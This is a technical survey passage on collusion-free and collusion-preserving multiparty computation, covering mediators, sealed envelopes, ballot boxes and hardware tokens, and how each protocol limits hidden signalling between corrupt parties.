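Designers usually build large protocols from smaller ones and need to know that the guarantees still hold. Alwen and colleagues proved a composition theorem for this. Suppose a protocol ρ uses φ as a subroutine, and π is a collusion-preserving replacement for φ. Then ρ with π in place of φ is a collusion-preserving replacement for the original ρ. The theorem requires that π and φ share information with other protocols only through a common set-up, such as a directory of public keys.

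The usual proof of such theorems treats the rest of ρ as part of the environment. If some environment could distinguish the combined protocol from the original, then a larger environment that runs both that environment and the rest of ρ could distinguish π from φ, which contradicts the assumption that π is collusion-preserving. The environment must be able to exchange messages with the attackers during the run, because the rest of ρ may do so while π is still running. For collusion-free protocols, the 2009 paper by Alwen and colleagues has such a theorem only for subroutines that run one after another.

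Composition also explains why a definition should cover runs in which every party is corrupt. A protocol for three parties may have each pair run a smaller protocol as part of it. If parties 1 and 2 are corrupt, their smaller protocol has no honest participant, even though party 3 is honest. A definition that applies only when someone is honest guarantees nothing about that smaller protocol, so parties 1 and 2 might exchange unlimited information through it and use that information in the larger one. Alwen and colleagues identified this gap in the envelope-based protocols of Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali, which rely on an honest participant to notice forbidden messages.

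### Attackers for each line of communication

Canetti and Vald independently developed another model with an environment at about the same time. They assign an attacker to each end of each line of communication, so three servers have six attackers, compared with three in the 2012 model of Alwen and colleagues. A message from server 1 to server 2 goes to the attacker at server 1's end of the line, then to the environment, then to the attacker at server 2's end, and finally to server 2. The attackers can contact one another only through the environment or an ideal functionality.

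The finer division matters for anonymity. Suppose either Alice or Bob talks to Carol, who later passes the information to Dave without saying where it came from. The source stays anonymous only if Carol is honest. But if one attacker handles all of Carol's traffic, it can connect her conversation with Alice to her message to Dave without corrupting her. Canetti and Vald conclude that a model with one attacker per party cannot distinguish an honest Carol from a corrupt one.

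Canetti and Vald give a formal example with two senders and one receiver. The ideal functionality delivers a message from one of the senders without revealing which. The protocol delivers messages only from sender 1, so the receiver always knows the source. A message from sender 2 never arrives, but it can block a later one from sender 1. A single simulator that handles all of the receiver's traffic can imitate this blocking, because it sees sender 2's message and can then hold back sender 1's. If each line has its own simulator, the one for sender 1 cannot detect whether sender 2 has sent anything, so it cannot tell when to hold a message back. The protocol is plainly not anonymous, yet it passes the 2012 test of Alwen and colleagues, which allows the single simulator. It fails Canetti and Vald's test, which requires a separate one for each line.

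Their model can also describe clusters of colluding parties. An ideal functionality can forward messages among some simulators but not others, which divides the parties into clusters that share information internally. For instance, five servers run by two companies could form two clusters. A protocol that meets the definition must not let the clusters communicate with each other more than the functionality does. Lu contrasts this with collusion preservation, where each corrupted party works in isolation.

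Canetti and Vald use the same approach to define confinement, which means that secrets do not cross a fixed boundary even if all the parties misbehave. They divide both the parties and the environment into a high side and a low side. The high part of the environment draws a random bit, and the low part tries to guess it. Information may flow from the low part to the high part but not back. The protocol enforces confinement if the low part's guess is no better than a coin toss. The environment must be split because an undivided one could carry the bit across the boundary itself.

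### What the environment learns from shares

In the 2012 model of Alwen and colleagues, as in the main definition of Canetti and Vald, the environment can read what every attacker has seen. Laud and Pankova point out in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties* that threshold secret sharing therefore fails the test if every party has an attacker. The environment receives all the shares and can reconstruct the secret, and the simulators cannot produce matching shares without knowing it.

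Laud and Pankova encountered this problem because they wanted to stop an attacker from exposing one honest party's data to another honest party. For instance, in one three-party protocol, party 1 generates a key, and party 2 uses it to encrypt a secret and sends the result to party 3. If party 1 deliberately chooses a weak key, the honest party 3 can read the secret, while party 1 may learn nothing. To detect such leaks, Laud and Pankova had to examine what each honest party sees, as if that party were an attacker too.

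They therefore proposed a weaker definition that divides the parties into coalitions. One coalition of up to *t* parties may attack actively, while every other party follows the protocol and has its own passive attacker. The environment receives the view of only one coalition, so it never gets enough shares to reconstruct a secret that requires more than *t*. Secret sharing can meet this definition, but only because the definition assumes the coalitions will not combine what they know. Laud and Pankova consider this more realistic than assuming some parties are unconditionally honest.

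## Leaving each party only one acceptable message: envelopes, ballot boxes and hardware tokens

A player who gives a 10-bit input to a trusted party has 1,025 options: the 1,024 possible inputs, and refusing to take part. Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali point out in *Verifiably Secure Devices* that in a standard secure protocol for the same task, the player can easily have more than 2^1000 options, because the player also makes choices such as how to encrypt each message and which random questions to ask when checking a proof. Corrupt players can use any of these extra choices to communicate.

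One family of protocols removes the extra choices with forced messages. A forced message has only one acceptable value once the sender has chosen its input or its move in the game, and the other parties can detect any other.

The toy signature scheme described earlier shows how to leave a party only one acceptable message. The signer hid the number 7 by using it as the random number *r*. Suppose the signer must instead use a number it committed to in advance. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, like a locked box. If the committed number is 9, the only valid signature on the message 4 is (6, 4). The signer cannot change this pair, even though nobody else can predict it.

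The other parties still have to check that the signer used the committed number. The signer cannot show them *r*, because anyone who knows *r* can work out the secret key. It can give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But ordinary zero-knowledge proofs use fresh random numbers, so the signer could hide its message in the proof instead.

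### The envelope protocol

Lepinski and colleagues solved this problem in 2005 with a protocol that has a random phase followed by a deterministic one. In poker, the players generate all their keys and random numbers before anyone deals a card. Corrupt players can hide messages in this first phase, but they have no cards to reveal yet. They could have exchanged the same messages before an ideal game, when players may talk freely.

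The deterministic phase is the game itself. It adapts a protocol that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987, in which the players hold shares of the game's state, such as the order of the deck. They compute on these shares by broadcasting encrypted messages and prove in zero knowledge that each message is correct. In the original protocol, players use fresh random numbers for the encryptions and the proofs. Lepinski and colleagues instead take the numbers for the encryptions from the random phase, where the players published commitments to them.

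The proofs are unique zero-knowledge proofs. Each prover has a secret key and a matching public key. If only one secret value makes the statement true, only one proof of it passes the check. Each broadcast therefore has a single acceptable value, and the honest players stop the game if they see any other.

Anyone who has the prover's secret key can read the secret value behind each of these proofs. If player 2 had player 1's key, it could read player 1's secret values while the honest players saw only valid proofs. The protocol therefore has to give player 1 a key that no accomplice can know.

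Player 1 cannot generate the key itself, because it could tell player 2 in advance which key it was going to pick. The players cannot generate it together by broadcast either, because player 2 could read player 1's messages with a decryption key that the two had agreed on beforehand. The random phase therefore ends with sealed envelopes:

1. The players jointly generate everyone's keys and random numbers in the form of shares, so that nobody has a complete secret yet. They publish the public keys and the commitments.
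2. Each player puts its shares of the other players' secrets into envelopes, one for each recipient, and places them all on the table.
3. Once all the envelopes are on the table, the players open the ones addressed to them.
4. Each player combines its shares and compares the result with the published commitments. If they do not match, it stops the protocol.

This works if at least one player is honest, because player 2 cannot predict the share in the honest player's envelope to player 1. The players must put down all their envelopes before opening any, since otherwise player 1 could read its new key and put a copy in its envelope for player 2. After this step, the players communicate only by broadcast.

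Player 1 can still reveal part of its key through its moves in the game, such as its bets. But the moves in a finite game can carry only a fixed number of bits, regardless of key length, so Lepinski and colleagues make the keys long enough that leaking this many bits does not help an accomplice.

### Why the game must be finite and its moves public

Lepinski and colleagues proved that this approach works for every finite game with publicly observable actions, such as poker, where everyone immediately sees each move. The proof assumes that there are trapdoor permutations, functions that anyone can compute but that are infeasible to reverse without a secret. Any number of players may be corrupt as long as one is honest.

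They also proved that neither restriction on the game can simply be dropped. A variant of the earlier card game, in which player 1 sees three cards and each player guesses the colour of one, shows why the game must be finite. In the variant, player 1 decides after each round whether to play another, and the dealer announces the results only at the end.

Suppose player 1 received 1,000 secret bits in envelopes and, before the game, agreed with player 2 on a random string of 1,000 bits. In each round, player 1 guesses red if its next secret bit matches the next bit of the string, and black if it does not. After 1,000 rounds, player 2 has all of player 1's secrets and can work out the colour of its own card in round 1,001. A longer key would only take more rounds. Using fresh envelopes during the game would not help either, because player 1 could write the colours of the cards on the paper inside.

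To show why moves must be public, Lepinski and colleagues compare two versions of draw poker. In ordinary poker, a player announces which of their five cards they will replace. In the variant, which they call Poker′, the other players learn only how many cards the player replaces. Both games have protocols that are secure in the standard sense, but only ordinary poker has a collusion-free one.

In Poker′, a player who wants to replace two cards can choose among ten pairs. In the ideal game, the others see only the number two, so they learn nothing from the choice of pair. In a protocol, the player has to send a message that depends on the pair, such as an encryption of it. Even if each pair has only one acceptable encryption, the player can compute all ten and choose a pair whose encryption begins with the bits they want to send. A choice among ten pairs can carry about three bits, although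 the player may have to give up a good card to send them.

The formal proof uses another version of the card game. Player 1's guess is now private, but the dealer shows it to player 2 one time in ten, at random. In the ideal game, player 1 can use its guess to tell player 2 the colour of card 2, but player 2 is still right at most 55% of the time. In any protocol that uses broadcast and envelopes, corrupt players can achieve correlations that the ideal game rules out. For instance, player 1 can choose its guess by looking at the messages each guess would produce.

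A designer can get around this restriction by changing the game. In Poker′, the dealer could privately give the player a random code word for each of the 32 sets of cards, and the player would announce the code word for its choice. The move would be public, but the other players could not tell which cards it meant. The player could signal through its choice of code word, but this signalling would be part of the ideal game. Lepinski and colleagues argue that a coalition would generally still have much less power than in an ordinary secure protocol for the original game.

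### Ballot boxes

To allow private moves, Lepinski and Micali (2005), in *The Security Power of the Ballot Box*, add a device that shuffles identical sealed envelopes so that nobody knows their new order, like a bingo machine. All the randomness in their protocol comes from this box, and honest players make no random choices. They announced that such protocols can evaluate any function and are collusion-free even for games with secret actions.

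Even one bit of signalling can substantially raise a player's payoff in such games. In *Rational Secure Computation and Ideal Mechanism Design*, Izmalkov, Micali and Lepinski give an example in which player 1 is one of two types with equal probability, and player 2 has to choose between two moves without knowing player 1's type. One move can earn player 2 a payoff of 2 against the first type, and the other can earn it 1 against the second type. If player 2 always makes the first move, it earns 1 on average. If player 1 can send one bit to reveal its type, player 2 earns 1.5 on average.

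In their ballot-box protocols, each player commits to an input and then has only one acceptable action at each step, apart from aborting. The other players may not notice a wrong action immediately. For example, if a player seals the wrong number in an envelope, the others find out only when someone opens it.

Izmalkov, Lepinski and Micali (2008), in *Perfect Implementation of Normal-Form Mechanisms*, show how to compute with envelopes, encoding each bit in the contents of five. To combine two bits, a mediator performs a fixed sequence of public operations on the ten envelopes, such as shuffling some and opening others, and ends up with five envelopes that encode the result. The opened envelopes show only random values. Because everyone can watch each step, the players do not have to trust the mediator with any secrets.

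The number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the computation. This is far better than preparing an envelope for every possible combination of inputs, which would take 2^300 envelopes for two players with 150-bit inputs, more than there are elementary particles in the universe. But a language model would still require far too many steps. LLaMA-7B needs roughly seven billion multiplications to produce one token, and each multiplication takes many single-bit operations.

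In *Verifiably Secure Devices*, a player enters a private bit using two identical-looking envelopes whose contents everyone knows. The player takes the envelopes out of sight, then returns them in the same order to enter 0 or swapped to enter 1. An accomplice cannot see which the player chose. In Poker′, by contrast, each choice of cards would have produced a different encryption.

From then on, all the envelopes stay with a "verifiable device", a person or machine whose every action the players can check. In a correct run, the public record is the same whatever the inputs are. A player who walks away cannot stop the computation, unlike in the ballot-box protocols of 2005, where each player held an essential share of the state. The protocol treats a player who does nothing as having entered 0, but hiding this inaction would take an additional gadget.

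The new design also removes some shared randomness. In the 2005 protocols, players publicly opened five shuffled envelopes, so they all saw the same random order. Izmalkov and colleagues give an example of two players who receive private recommendations for a game. If both follow them, each earns 10/3 on average. But if they share a random bit, they can ignore the recommendations and use it to choose between two other outcomes that each pay 100 to one player and nothing to the other, raising their average to 50 each. In the later protocol, only the device has access to any random values, and it cannot show them to the players during the run.

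### Hardware tokens

Envelopes and ballot boxes require everyone to be in the same room. Computers would remove this requirement, but Izmalkov and colleagues rejected them as trusted devices in their 2008 paper. A manufacturer can build in hidden functions, and an attacker can sometimes reconstruct a computer's keys by measuring its power use.

In *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2022) accept some of this risk so that the parties can work over a network. Each party has a hardware token, a small computer meant to keep its contents secret even from its owner. The parties communicate only by authenticated broadcast, which delivers every message to everyone and shows who sent it. Lu gives the full protocol in her thesis.

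An honest manufacturer puts the same secret keys into every token. The parties agree on a function *f* and a session number, and choose one party as the leader. The protocol then takes two rounds of broadcast:

1. Each party except the leader enters its input into its own token. From the secret keys and the session number, the token calculates an encryption key, which is the same in all the tokens, and a signing key for that party. It encrypts and signs the input, and the party broadcasts the result.
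2. The leader enters these messages and its own input into its token. The token checks the signatures, decrypts the inputs, computes *f*, and encrypts each party's output.
3. The leader broadcasts the encrypted outputs, and each party uses its own token to decrypt the one addressed to it.

The parties never choose random numbers. Once a party has entered its input, the tokens' keys and the session number completely determine its message. The other parties can use the signature to check that the message came from a token.

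The protocol avoids the problem with broadcast-only protocols by having the tokens generate the random numbers from internal keys that their owners cannot read. Corrupt parties therefore cannot agree on the numbers beforehand, so an owner with a narrow outside channel has no decryption key to send to an accomplice.

Each token must accept a session number only once. Otherwise a party could enter several inputs under the same number, look at the encryption of each, and broadcast one that carries a hidden message. For example, it could look for an input whose first two bits match those of its encryption, so that an accomplice could read them from the broadcast. With a single attempt, the party must choose its input before seeing the encryption. This is also why the protocol can handle private moves, which the envelope protocol cannot.

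The token must therefore store the session numbers it has used and stop working when its memory is full. Lu suggests storing the list outside the token in a hash chain, a data structure that lets the token detect any change. Another option is a Bloom filter, a compact record that sometimes marks an unused number as used. Such an error wastes a session number but does not weaken security.

As in the multiplication example, the security proof must show how isolated simulators can all produce the same random-looking messages. Lu gives the simulators a special command that makes the tokens return the same signed encryptions of zero to every simulator. These look like encryptions of real inputs but contain no information about them, and they are valid only for that session.

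Lu proved that the protocol is collusion-preserving as long as no party aborts. The guarantee also provides no protection when every party is corrupt, because the ideal functionality then lets them all communicate freely. The protocol therefore doesn't close the gap described earlier, which arises when a component of a larger protocol has no honest participant.

Another drawback of the protocol is that, if the inputs are shares of model weights, the leader's token decrypts all of them and contains the entire model while it computes.

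### Aborts and deposits

A corrupt party can always broadcast something other than the one message the protocol accepts. Lu's example is a poker player who announces, "I have an ace of spades; let's collude!" The honest parties notice that the message has no valid signature and stop the protocol, but the player's accomplices have already heard it.

A party can also signal by quitting. For example, a poker player could quit whenever they hold the three of spades. In a game with several hands, they could quit in the first hand if they have no ace, or in the second if they have no king.

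The protocol does identify the party responsible. Every correct message has a signature that anyone can check with a public key, so even an outsider who only watches the broadcasts can tell who sent an invalid message or failed to send one. Lu uses this to make cheating expensive. Each party deposits an amount *d* before the protocol starts, and the deposits are returned only if all the parties agree. One honest party can therefore block the refund after an abort. If *t* parties are corrupt and γ is what they gain by colluding, then cheating does not pay as long as

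*t* × *d* > γ.

If two corrupt servers could gain $10 million, for example, each deposit would have to be more than $5 million.

This scheme also punishes the honest parties, because they lose their deposits too. They would be better off ignoring the abort and agreeing to the refund, and if the corrupt parties expect this, the deposit no longer deters them. Lu describes an alternative that refunds everyone except the cheater. Each deposit then has to exceed γ, since the corrupt parties can send their message by forfeiting only one deposit. But something has to check every message to decide who cheated. A blockchain, which is a public ledger, could do this if the parties sent their messages through it, but corrupt parties might then use the blockchain itself to communicate. Lu leaves this problem open.

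Setting any such penalty also requires estimating what the cheaters stand to gain. In *Verifiably Secure Devices*, Izmalkov and colleagues object that a mechanism's designer generally does not know the players' preferences and so cannot be sure that a fine is large enough.

### Compromised tokens and dishonest broadcast

The simple token protocol fails completely if the secret keys leak. Because all the tokens can calculate the same encryption key, anyone with the leaked keys can decrypt every party's input. Ciampi and colleagues therefore add a second protocol with fallback security, which keeps the ordinary guarantees of multiparty computation when the tokens fail.

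In this version, the parties run an ordinary multiparty computation, and each token computes its owner's messages. No token decrypts everyone's inputs. The random numbers come from both the token and the owner. If the token generates 0110 and the owner supplies 1010, the token uses 1100, which has a 1 wherever the two strings differ. When the token works properly, the owner cannot control or predict the result and so cannot hide anything in its messages. If the token's keys have leaked, the owner's string still keeps the result secret.

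This protects honest parties' inputs even if all the tokens' keys have leaked and the corrupt parties have reprogrammed their own tokens. If an attacker can also reprogram the honest parties' tokens, Lu suggests that each owner compute its messages through a secure two-party protocol with its token, so that the token never sees the owner's input. This takes more communication, and the parties can no longer identify who caused an abort, because a faulty token can stop responding.

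A dishonest broadcast channel can pass private messages between corrupt parties, which breaks collusion preservation even if every token works properly. It can also deliver an invalid message to only one honest party, so that this party aborts while the others continue. The inputs stay private because the tokens encrypt and sign everything, but the honest parties may no longer agree on whether the protocol finished or who disrupted it.

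### How the approaches compare

Lu compares the token protocol with the envelope protocol and with the mediated protocols of Alwen and colleagues. The last row of the table adds the ballot-box protocol from *Verifiably Secure Devices*.

| Approach | What it relies on | Private moves | What a party can signal by aborting | Identifying who aborted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes (Lepinski and colleagues) | Broadcast, envelopes and everyone in one room | No | Many bits, up to a polynomial in the key length | Yes |
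| Mediator (Alwen and colleagues) | An honest mediator and no other channels | Yes | At least about the logarithm of the key length, in games with several stages | Not if the mediator is dishonest |
| Tokens (Ciampi and colleagues) | Authenticated broadcast and honestly made tokens | Yes | An entire message, at the cost of a deposit | Yes, even if token keys leak |
| Ballot box (Izmalkov and colleagues) | Identical envelopes, a shuffling device and everyone in one room | Yes | Very little, since quitting counts as entering 0 | Yes, unless the design hides aborts |

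A dishonest mediator can ignore a party's messages and behave as if that party had quit. The other parties hear only from the mediator, so they cannot tell whether the mediator or the missing party is at fault. With tokens and broadcast, they can check the signatures themselves.

Lu also proved that tokens with authenticated broadcast are a weaker assumption than an honest mediator. An honest mediator could run every token's program and forward each message to all the parties, so it can do everything that tokens and broadcast can. Tokens and broadcast can't do everything a mediator can, because when a corrupt party broadcasts a secret, its accomplices receive it immediately, whereas an honest mediator would discard the invalid message before it reached them.

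## Routing every message through a mediator

Protocols that use envelopes and ballot boxes leave parties no choice of message, but the physical setup can easily give them other ways to communicate secretly. In 2008, Alwen and colleagues pointed out that the organisers would have to control how envelopes travel, when each step happens, whether the paper has marks on it and even how warm the envelopes are. They proposed instead to let parties choose their messages freely but communicate only with a mediator, which adds enough fresh randomness to every message to destroy anything hidden in it.

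Cryptographers call this arrangement a star network, with the mediator at the centre. The mediator resembles the warden in Simmons's story about the two prisoners, except that it rewrites every message it passes on. The warden passed on innocent-looking messages unchanged, so the messages hidden in them survived.

### Replacing the sender's randomness

A mediator can change the random part of an encrypted message without being able to read the message. ElGamal encryption, which is related to the signature scheme in the earlier example, allows this. Suppose the receiver's secret key is 3 and its public key is 2^3 = 8, again modulo 11. To encrypt the number 5, the sender picks a random number *k*, say 2, and computes the pair (2^*k*, 5 × 8^*k*), which is (4, 1). The receiver divides the second number by the cube of the first and gets 5.

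A corrupt sender could choose *k* so that the first number carries a hidden message. The mediator therefore picks its own random number, say 4, and multiplies the pair by (2^4, 8^4), which is (5, 4). The result, (9, 4), still decrypts to 5, but its first number was equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10, whatever *k* the sender chose. This is called re-randomization, and the mediator needs only the receiver's public key to do it. Alwen and colleagues argued that an ordinary router could do this, since many routers already perform similar cryptographic operations on the traffic they relay.

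They built two protocols on this principle. One is for commitments, the digital counterpart of a locked box:

1. The sender commits to a message *m* using a random number *r*, which gives *c* = Com(*m*, *r*). It sends *c* to the mediator and proves in zero knowledge that it knows *m* and *r*.
2. The mediator puts *c* inside a second commitment, *c*′ = Com(*c*, *r*′), and sends *c*′ to the receiver.
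3. To open the box, the sender gives *m* and *r* to the mediator.
4. The mediator passes on only *m*, and proves in zero knowledge that *c*′ contains a commitment to *m*.

The sender can still choose *r* so that *c* begins with particular bits, but the receiver never sees *c* or *r*. The mediator cannot replace *m* with another message, because its proof would fail. In this simple version, the mediator reads *m* when the sender opens the box. In a more elaborate version, the sender encrypts *m* with the receiver's key and the mediator re-randomizes the ciphertext without reading *m*.

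The sender must be unable to predict what the receiver sees, as well as unable to control it. Suppose the sender could work out the first bit of the receiver's commitment *c*′ before taking its own last step. The two could agree to treat this bit as a message whenever the run finishes. The sender would then let the run finish if the bit matched the one it wanted to send, and quit otherwise. Half of all runs would deliver the sender's bit, even though the mediator chose the first bit of *c*′ at random.

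The other protocol is a zero-knowledge proof that the prover can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. (Any statement with an efficiently checkable proof can be translated into a statement of this kind.) In the classic version, the prover shuffles the three colours and commits to the colours at the ends of every line. The verifier picks a line, the prover reveals the colours at that line's ends, and they repeat this many times. The prover can hide messages in its commitments, and the verifier can hide them in its choice of line. With 1,024 lines, each choice can carry ten bits.

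The mediator blocks both channels by wrapping the prover's commitments in its own and secretly shuffling the list of lines after committing to the new order. When the verifier picks a line, the mediator asks the prover about the corresponding line in the shuffled list, so the prover receives a random request. The prover reveals the two colours to the mediator, which proves to the verifier in zero knowledge that they differ. The number of repetitions is the square of the number of lines, so a network with 100 lines takes 10,000. A prover can still signal about 13 bits by choosing which repetition to fail deliberately.

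### A compiler for any function

These protocols handle two tasks between two parties. In 2009, Alwen and colleagues gave a procedure, called a compiler, that turns an ordinary secure protocol for any function and any number of parties into a collusion-free one.

The compiler starts from a protocol in which the parties broadcast all their messages. Before the run, each party commits to its input. It also tosses coins jointly with the mediator, which gives the party random numbers that it cannot choose and gives the mediator a commitment to them. The compiler then replaces each broadcast with two steps:

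1. The party whose turn it is runs a two-party secure computation with the mediator. This works out the party's next message from its input, its random numbers and all the earlier messages. Only the mediator receives the result.
2. The mediator sends every other party a commitment to the message, using fresh random numbers for each.

At the end, the mediator runs another two-party computation with each party, which gives that party its output.

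Each party has only commitments to the earlier messages, so it needs the mediator's help to compute its own. The mediator can open those commitments but does not know the parties' inputs. It reads every message of the original protocol, but that protocol is secure even when all its messages are public.

In a compiled version of the earlier multiplication on shares, only the mediator would see the masked values, 86 and 78. Each server would receive its own commitments, which would look unrelated to the other server's, and a simulator could fake them by committing to any numbers.

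This would be enough if the mediator were honest and no party quit. But a dishonest mediator could change an honest party's message before committing to it, so the two-party computation also produces the party's signature on the message and the round number, and the mediator must commit to that signature too. Every later computation checks the signatures on all the earlier messages and gives no result if one is missing or wrong.

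Even with signatures, a corrupt party can sign two different messages for the same round. A dishonest mediator could then send one to some honest parties and the other to the rest, although the original protocol relies on everyone receiving the same broadcast. The compiler prevents this with a procedure called mediated broadcast. Each party signs the commitment it receives and returns the signature to the mediator. The mediator then sends each party a new commitment to all the signatures and proves to each one in zero knowledge that all the parties signed commitments to the same message. The parties never see each other's signatures, which could carry hidden messages.

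Alwen and colleagues proved that such a protocol exists for every function that can be computed in polynomial time, assuming enhanced trapdoor permutations exist. These are a slightly stronger version of the functions behind the envelope protocol. The mediator now does much more work than a router, because it has to take part in a secure computation for every message of the original protocol.

### Reducing an abort to one bit

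In the 2008 definition, everyone learns at once when a party quits, so in a protocol with *r* rounds a party can communicate about log *r* bits by choosing when to quit. Alwen and colleagues conjectured then that this was unavoidable, but their 2009 compiler reduces it to one bit.

Signatures make this harder because, when a party quits, the mediator has no signed message to commit to. If the mediator stopped there, the other parties would learn in which round someone quit. It instead commits to a fixed "dummy" value, and the parties can't distinguish this from a commitment to a real message. From then on, every two-party computation detects the dummy among the earlier messages and gives the mediator no result, so the mediator sends more dummy commitments. The parties carry on as usual until the end, when nobody gets an output.

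The parties then know that someone quit, but not who, how many or when. A party deciding whether to quit has no useful information to base the decision on, because it sees only commitments until the end. Once a party has received its output, it can no longer affect anyone else's output by quitting.

The drawback is that one party can deprive all the others of their outputs. The one-bit limit also applies to each computation separately. If poker players ran a new computation for each of 16 hands, a player could convey about four bits by choosing which hand to quit in.

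### What a dishonest mediator can and cannot do

If the mediator is dishonest, corrupt parties can use it to send each other anything they like, so the protocol is no longer collusion-free. It still has fallback security, which means the mediator and its accomplices cannot make an honest party accept a wrong result or learn more about that party's input than their own outputs reveal. Alwen and colleagues thought the FCC would suit the role of mediator in its own auctions because it has an interest in preventing collusion and a corrupt insider could not read or change the bids.

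However, the mediator can always stop the run, and it can choose when. Lu proved that no protocol in this model can guarantee fairness, where either all the parties get their outputs or none do. Suppose the mediator's last exchange is with Alice. Bob must already be able to work out his output, so if the mediator stops just before that exchange, a fair protocol must let Alice work out hers too. The last exchange is therefore unnecessary. The same argument removes the exchange before it, and so on, until Alice and Bob need no messages at all, which is impossible for a function that depends on both their inputs. The mediator may have to guess where to stop, but with 1,000 exchanges it would guess right about once in 1,000 runs, which is far too often for a security proof.

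For similar reasons, the honest parties may disagree about whether the run succeeded. Ciampi and colleagues designed their token protocol partly to avoid this problem and to make it easier to identify who aborted.

In a more serious attack, called forking, the mediator splits the parties into separate runs. In an auction with four bidders, it could put bidders 1 and 2 in one run and bidders 3 and 4 in another, and play the two missing bidders itself in each. Every bidder would see a valid auction with four participants, and each run would compute its result correctly, but the mediator would have made up half the bids.

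To prevent forking, the parties need a way to recognise each other's messages, which usually means knowing each other's public keys. But the mediator controls all communication, so it could hand out false keys. The protocols deal with this in different ways:

- In 2008, Alwen and colleagues assumed that the mediator makes one honest broadcast of everyone's keys, as if it posted them on a public noticeboard.
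- In the "trusted-PKI" version of the 2009 protocol, an outside authority gives all the parties the same list of keys. (PKI stands for public-key infrastructure.)
- In the "mediated-PKI" version, the mediator gives each party separate commitments to all the keys, and the parties have to assume that it is honest during this opening stage.

The keys can carry hidden messages too. A corrupt party could generate many keys and publish one that begins with the right bits, or choose a weak key that an accomplice can break. The 2008 protocol therefore makes each party generate its key from coins tossed jointly with the mediator and prove that it did so. The mediated-PKI version hides the keys inside commitments. The trusted-PKI version allows hidden messages in the keys but limits the damage, because the parties can publish their keys before they receive their inputs, when they have no secrets about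 the coming computation to reveal. Alwen and colleagues concede that this version loses some of the spirit of collusion-freeness, since parties can also adapt their strategies to each other's identities.

None of these measures stops a mediator from inventing a participant and registering a key for it. A bidder can check that a message came from the holder of a listed key, but not that the holder is a real company.

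### Hiding the progress of the computation

In the 2009 protocol, each party receives a new commitment in every round, so attackers with an outside channel can use the rounds as a common clock. The 2012 version by Alwen and colleagues removes this clock.

In a talk about the work, Alwen and colleagues described the mediator as running the original protocol "in her head". It keeps track of each party's state, which is the party's input, its random numbers, the messages it has received so far and the round number. But the mediator cannot read all of this state, because the state is split between it and the party. The party can open the commitments to its input and random numbers, while the mediator can open those to the messages and the round number. Each also holds the commitments that the other can open, so neither can change its part without the other noticing.

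A party advances the computation by sending the mediator a request. The two then run a secure computation on the combined state, which gives the mediator the party's outgoing messages for the next round and gives both fresh versions of their halves. The party gets no result until the last round. In this version, the original protocol works over insecure channels and authenticates its own messages, so the compiler needs no extra signatures or mediated broadcast.

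The mediator starts a new round only when every party has made at least one request. If one party makes ten requests while another is still idle, the mediator runs the same kind of computation ten times with the first party, which cannot tell whether the round has changed. That party also cannot tell whether it has received a message, who sent it, or whether its own state has changed. The 2009 protocol hid only the contents of the messages and the parties' internal states.

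The parties learn when the outputs are ready, and the ideal functionality has to allow for this. It counts a round as complete once every party has been active, and releases the outputs after a set number of rounds. A party that stops making requests therefore delays everyone's output, and an accomplice can notice the delay. The guarantee does not rule out this signal, because the ideal functionality permits it too.

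The main theorem covers a large class of functionalities. For each functionality *F* in the class, there are a program for the mediator and a protocol for the parties that together are collusion-preserving. If anything else takes the mediator's place, the same protocol keeps its ordinary security, even while other protocols are running. In his doctoral thesis, *Collusion Preserving Computation* (2011), Joël Alwen proves this by considering the worst possible replacement, which hands every message to a single attacker and delivers whatever that attacker tells it to. The theorem has several conditions:

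- *F* must be efficient to compute, and its behaviour must not depend on which parties are corrupt.
- Any corrupt party can abort, in which case everyone's output is "abort".
- *F* synchronizes the release of its outputs in the way just described.
- The parties need a set-up that lets them authenticate messages and compute securely over an ordinary network. They may use it only before the computation starts.

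A register of public keys can serve as the set-up if the parties must know the matching secret keys. The attackers must then choose which parties to corrupt before the run begins. This version also relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, a standard assumption in cryptography that someone who sees *g*^*a* and *g*^*b* cannot tell *g*^*ab* from a random element of the same group.

Without fallback security, the theorem would be trivial, because the mediator could collect all the inputs and compute *F* itself. A trusted poker dealer does this, but a dishonest one can read every hand and stack the deck. With the 2012 protocol, the players have to trust the mediator only to keep them apart and to deliver the outputs fairly.

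### Why an ordinary network is not enough

Even this much trust is a strong assumption, so Alwen and colleagues asked what any replacement for the mediator would need. They proved that any means of communication that works for every reasonable functionality must be isolating, have its own randomness and be programmable.

Isolation means that the network must not let the parties communicate more than the functionality does, even if all of them are corrupt and cooperate. Take a secret vote among eight candidates, where the system announces only the winner. If one party votes for candidate 6 and everyone else abstains, everyone learns the number 6, so the vote can carry three bits. Suppose the parties hold this vote over a network that can carry four bits. The environment gives party 1 four random bits and asks party 2 for them. Over the network, party 2 always gets them right. In the ideal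 vote, party 2 receives only three bits and is right at most half the time, so the environment can distinguish the network from the ideal vote.

Ordinary networks fail this test because they carry messages of any length. Encrypting or authenticating the connections makes no difference, since corrupt parties can send what they like over a secure connection too. Broadcast channels fail for the same reason. (The token protocol manages with broadcast only because it assumes that no party aborts or sends an invalid message.)

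Some functionalities let parties communicate so freely that isolating them adds little. In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, one bidder can send another a number of any size. The sender bids the number, the receiver bids more, and their accomplices bid zero. The receiver wins and learns the number from the price. This works even if only the winner learns the price.

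The means of communication needs randomness of its own. Suppose two parties want to toss a fair coin. If everything between them is deterministic, the result depends only on their own random numbers. Two corrupt parties can agree beforehand on the numbers party 1 will use. Party 2 can then simulate the run in advance and find one set of numbers for itself that makes the coin come up 0 and another that makes it come up 1. During the real run, party 2 can send party 1 a bit by choosing between them. A mediator that contributes its own random numbers prevents this, because party 2 can no longer predict the result.

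Programmability requires that the means of communication be adjustable to the task. If one functionality lets a party send one bit and another lets it send two, a device that can replace the two-bit version must let two bits through. It then fails the isolation test for the one-bit version, so no fixed device can serve for both. The mediator's program in the 2012 construction therefore depends on the functionality, and a mediator set up for an auction would need a new program to run a vote.

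These three properties are necessary, but Alwen and colleagues did not prove them sufficient. They consider the mediator one of the simplest digital means of communication that has all three. The open problems they listed in their talk included finding efficient protocols for auctions and determining when the mediator could work without storing any state.

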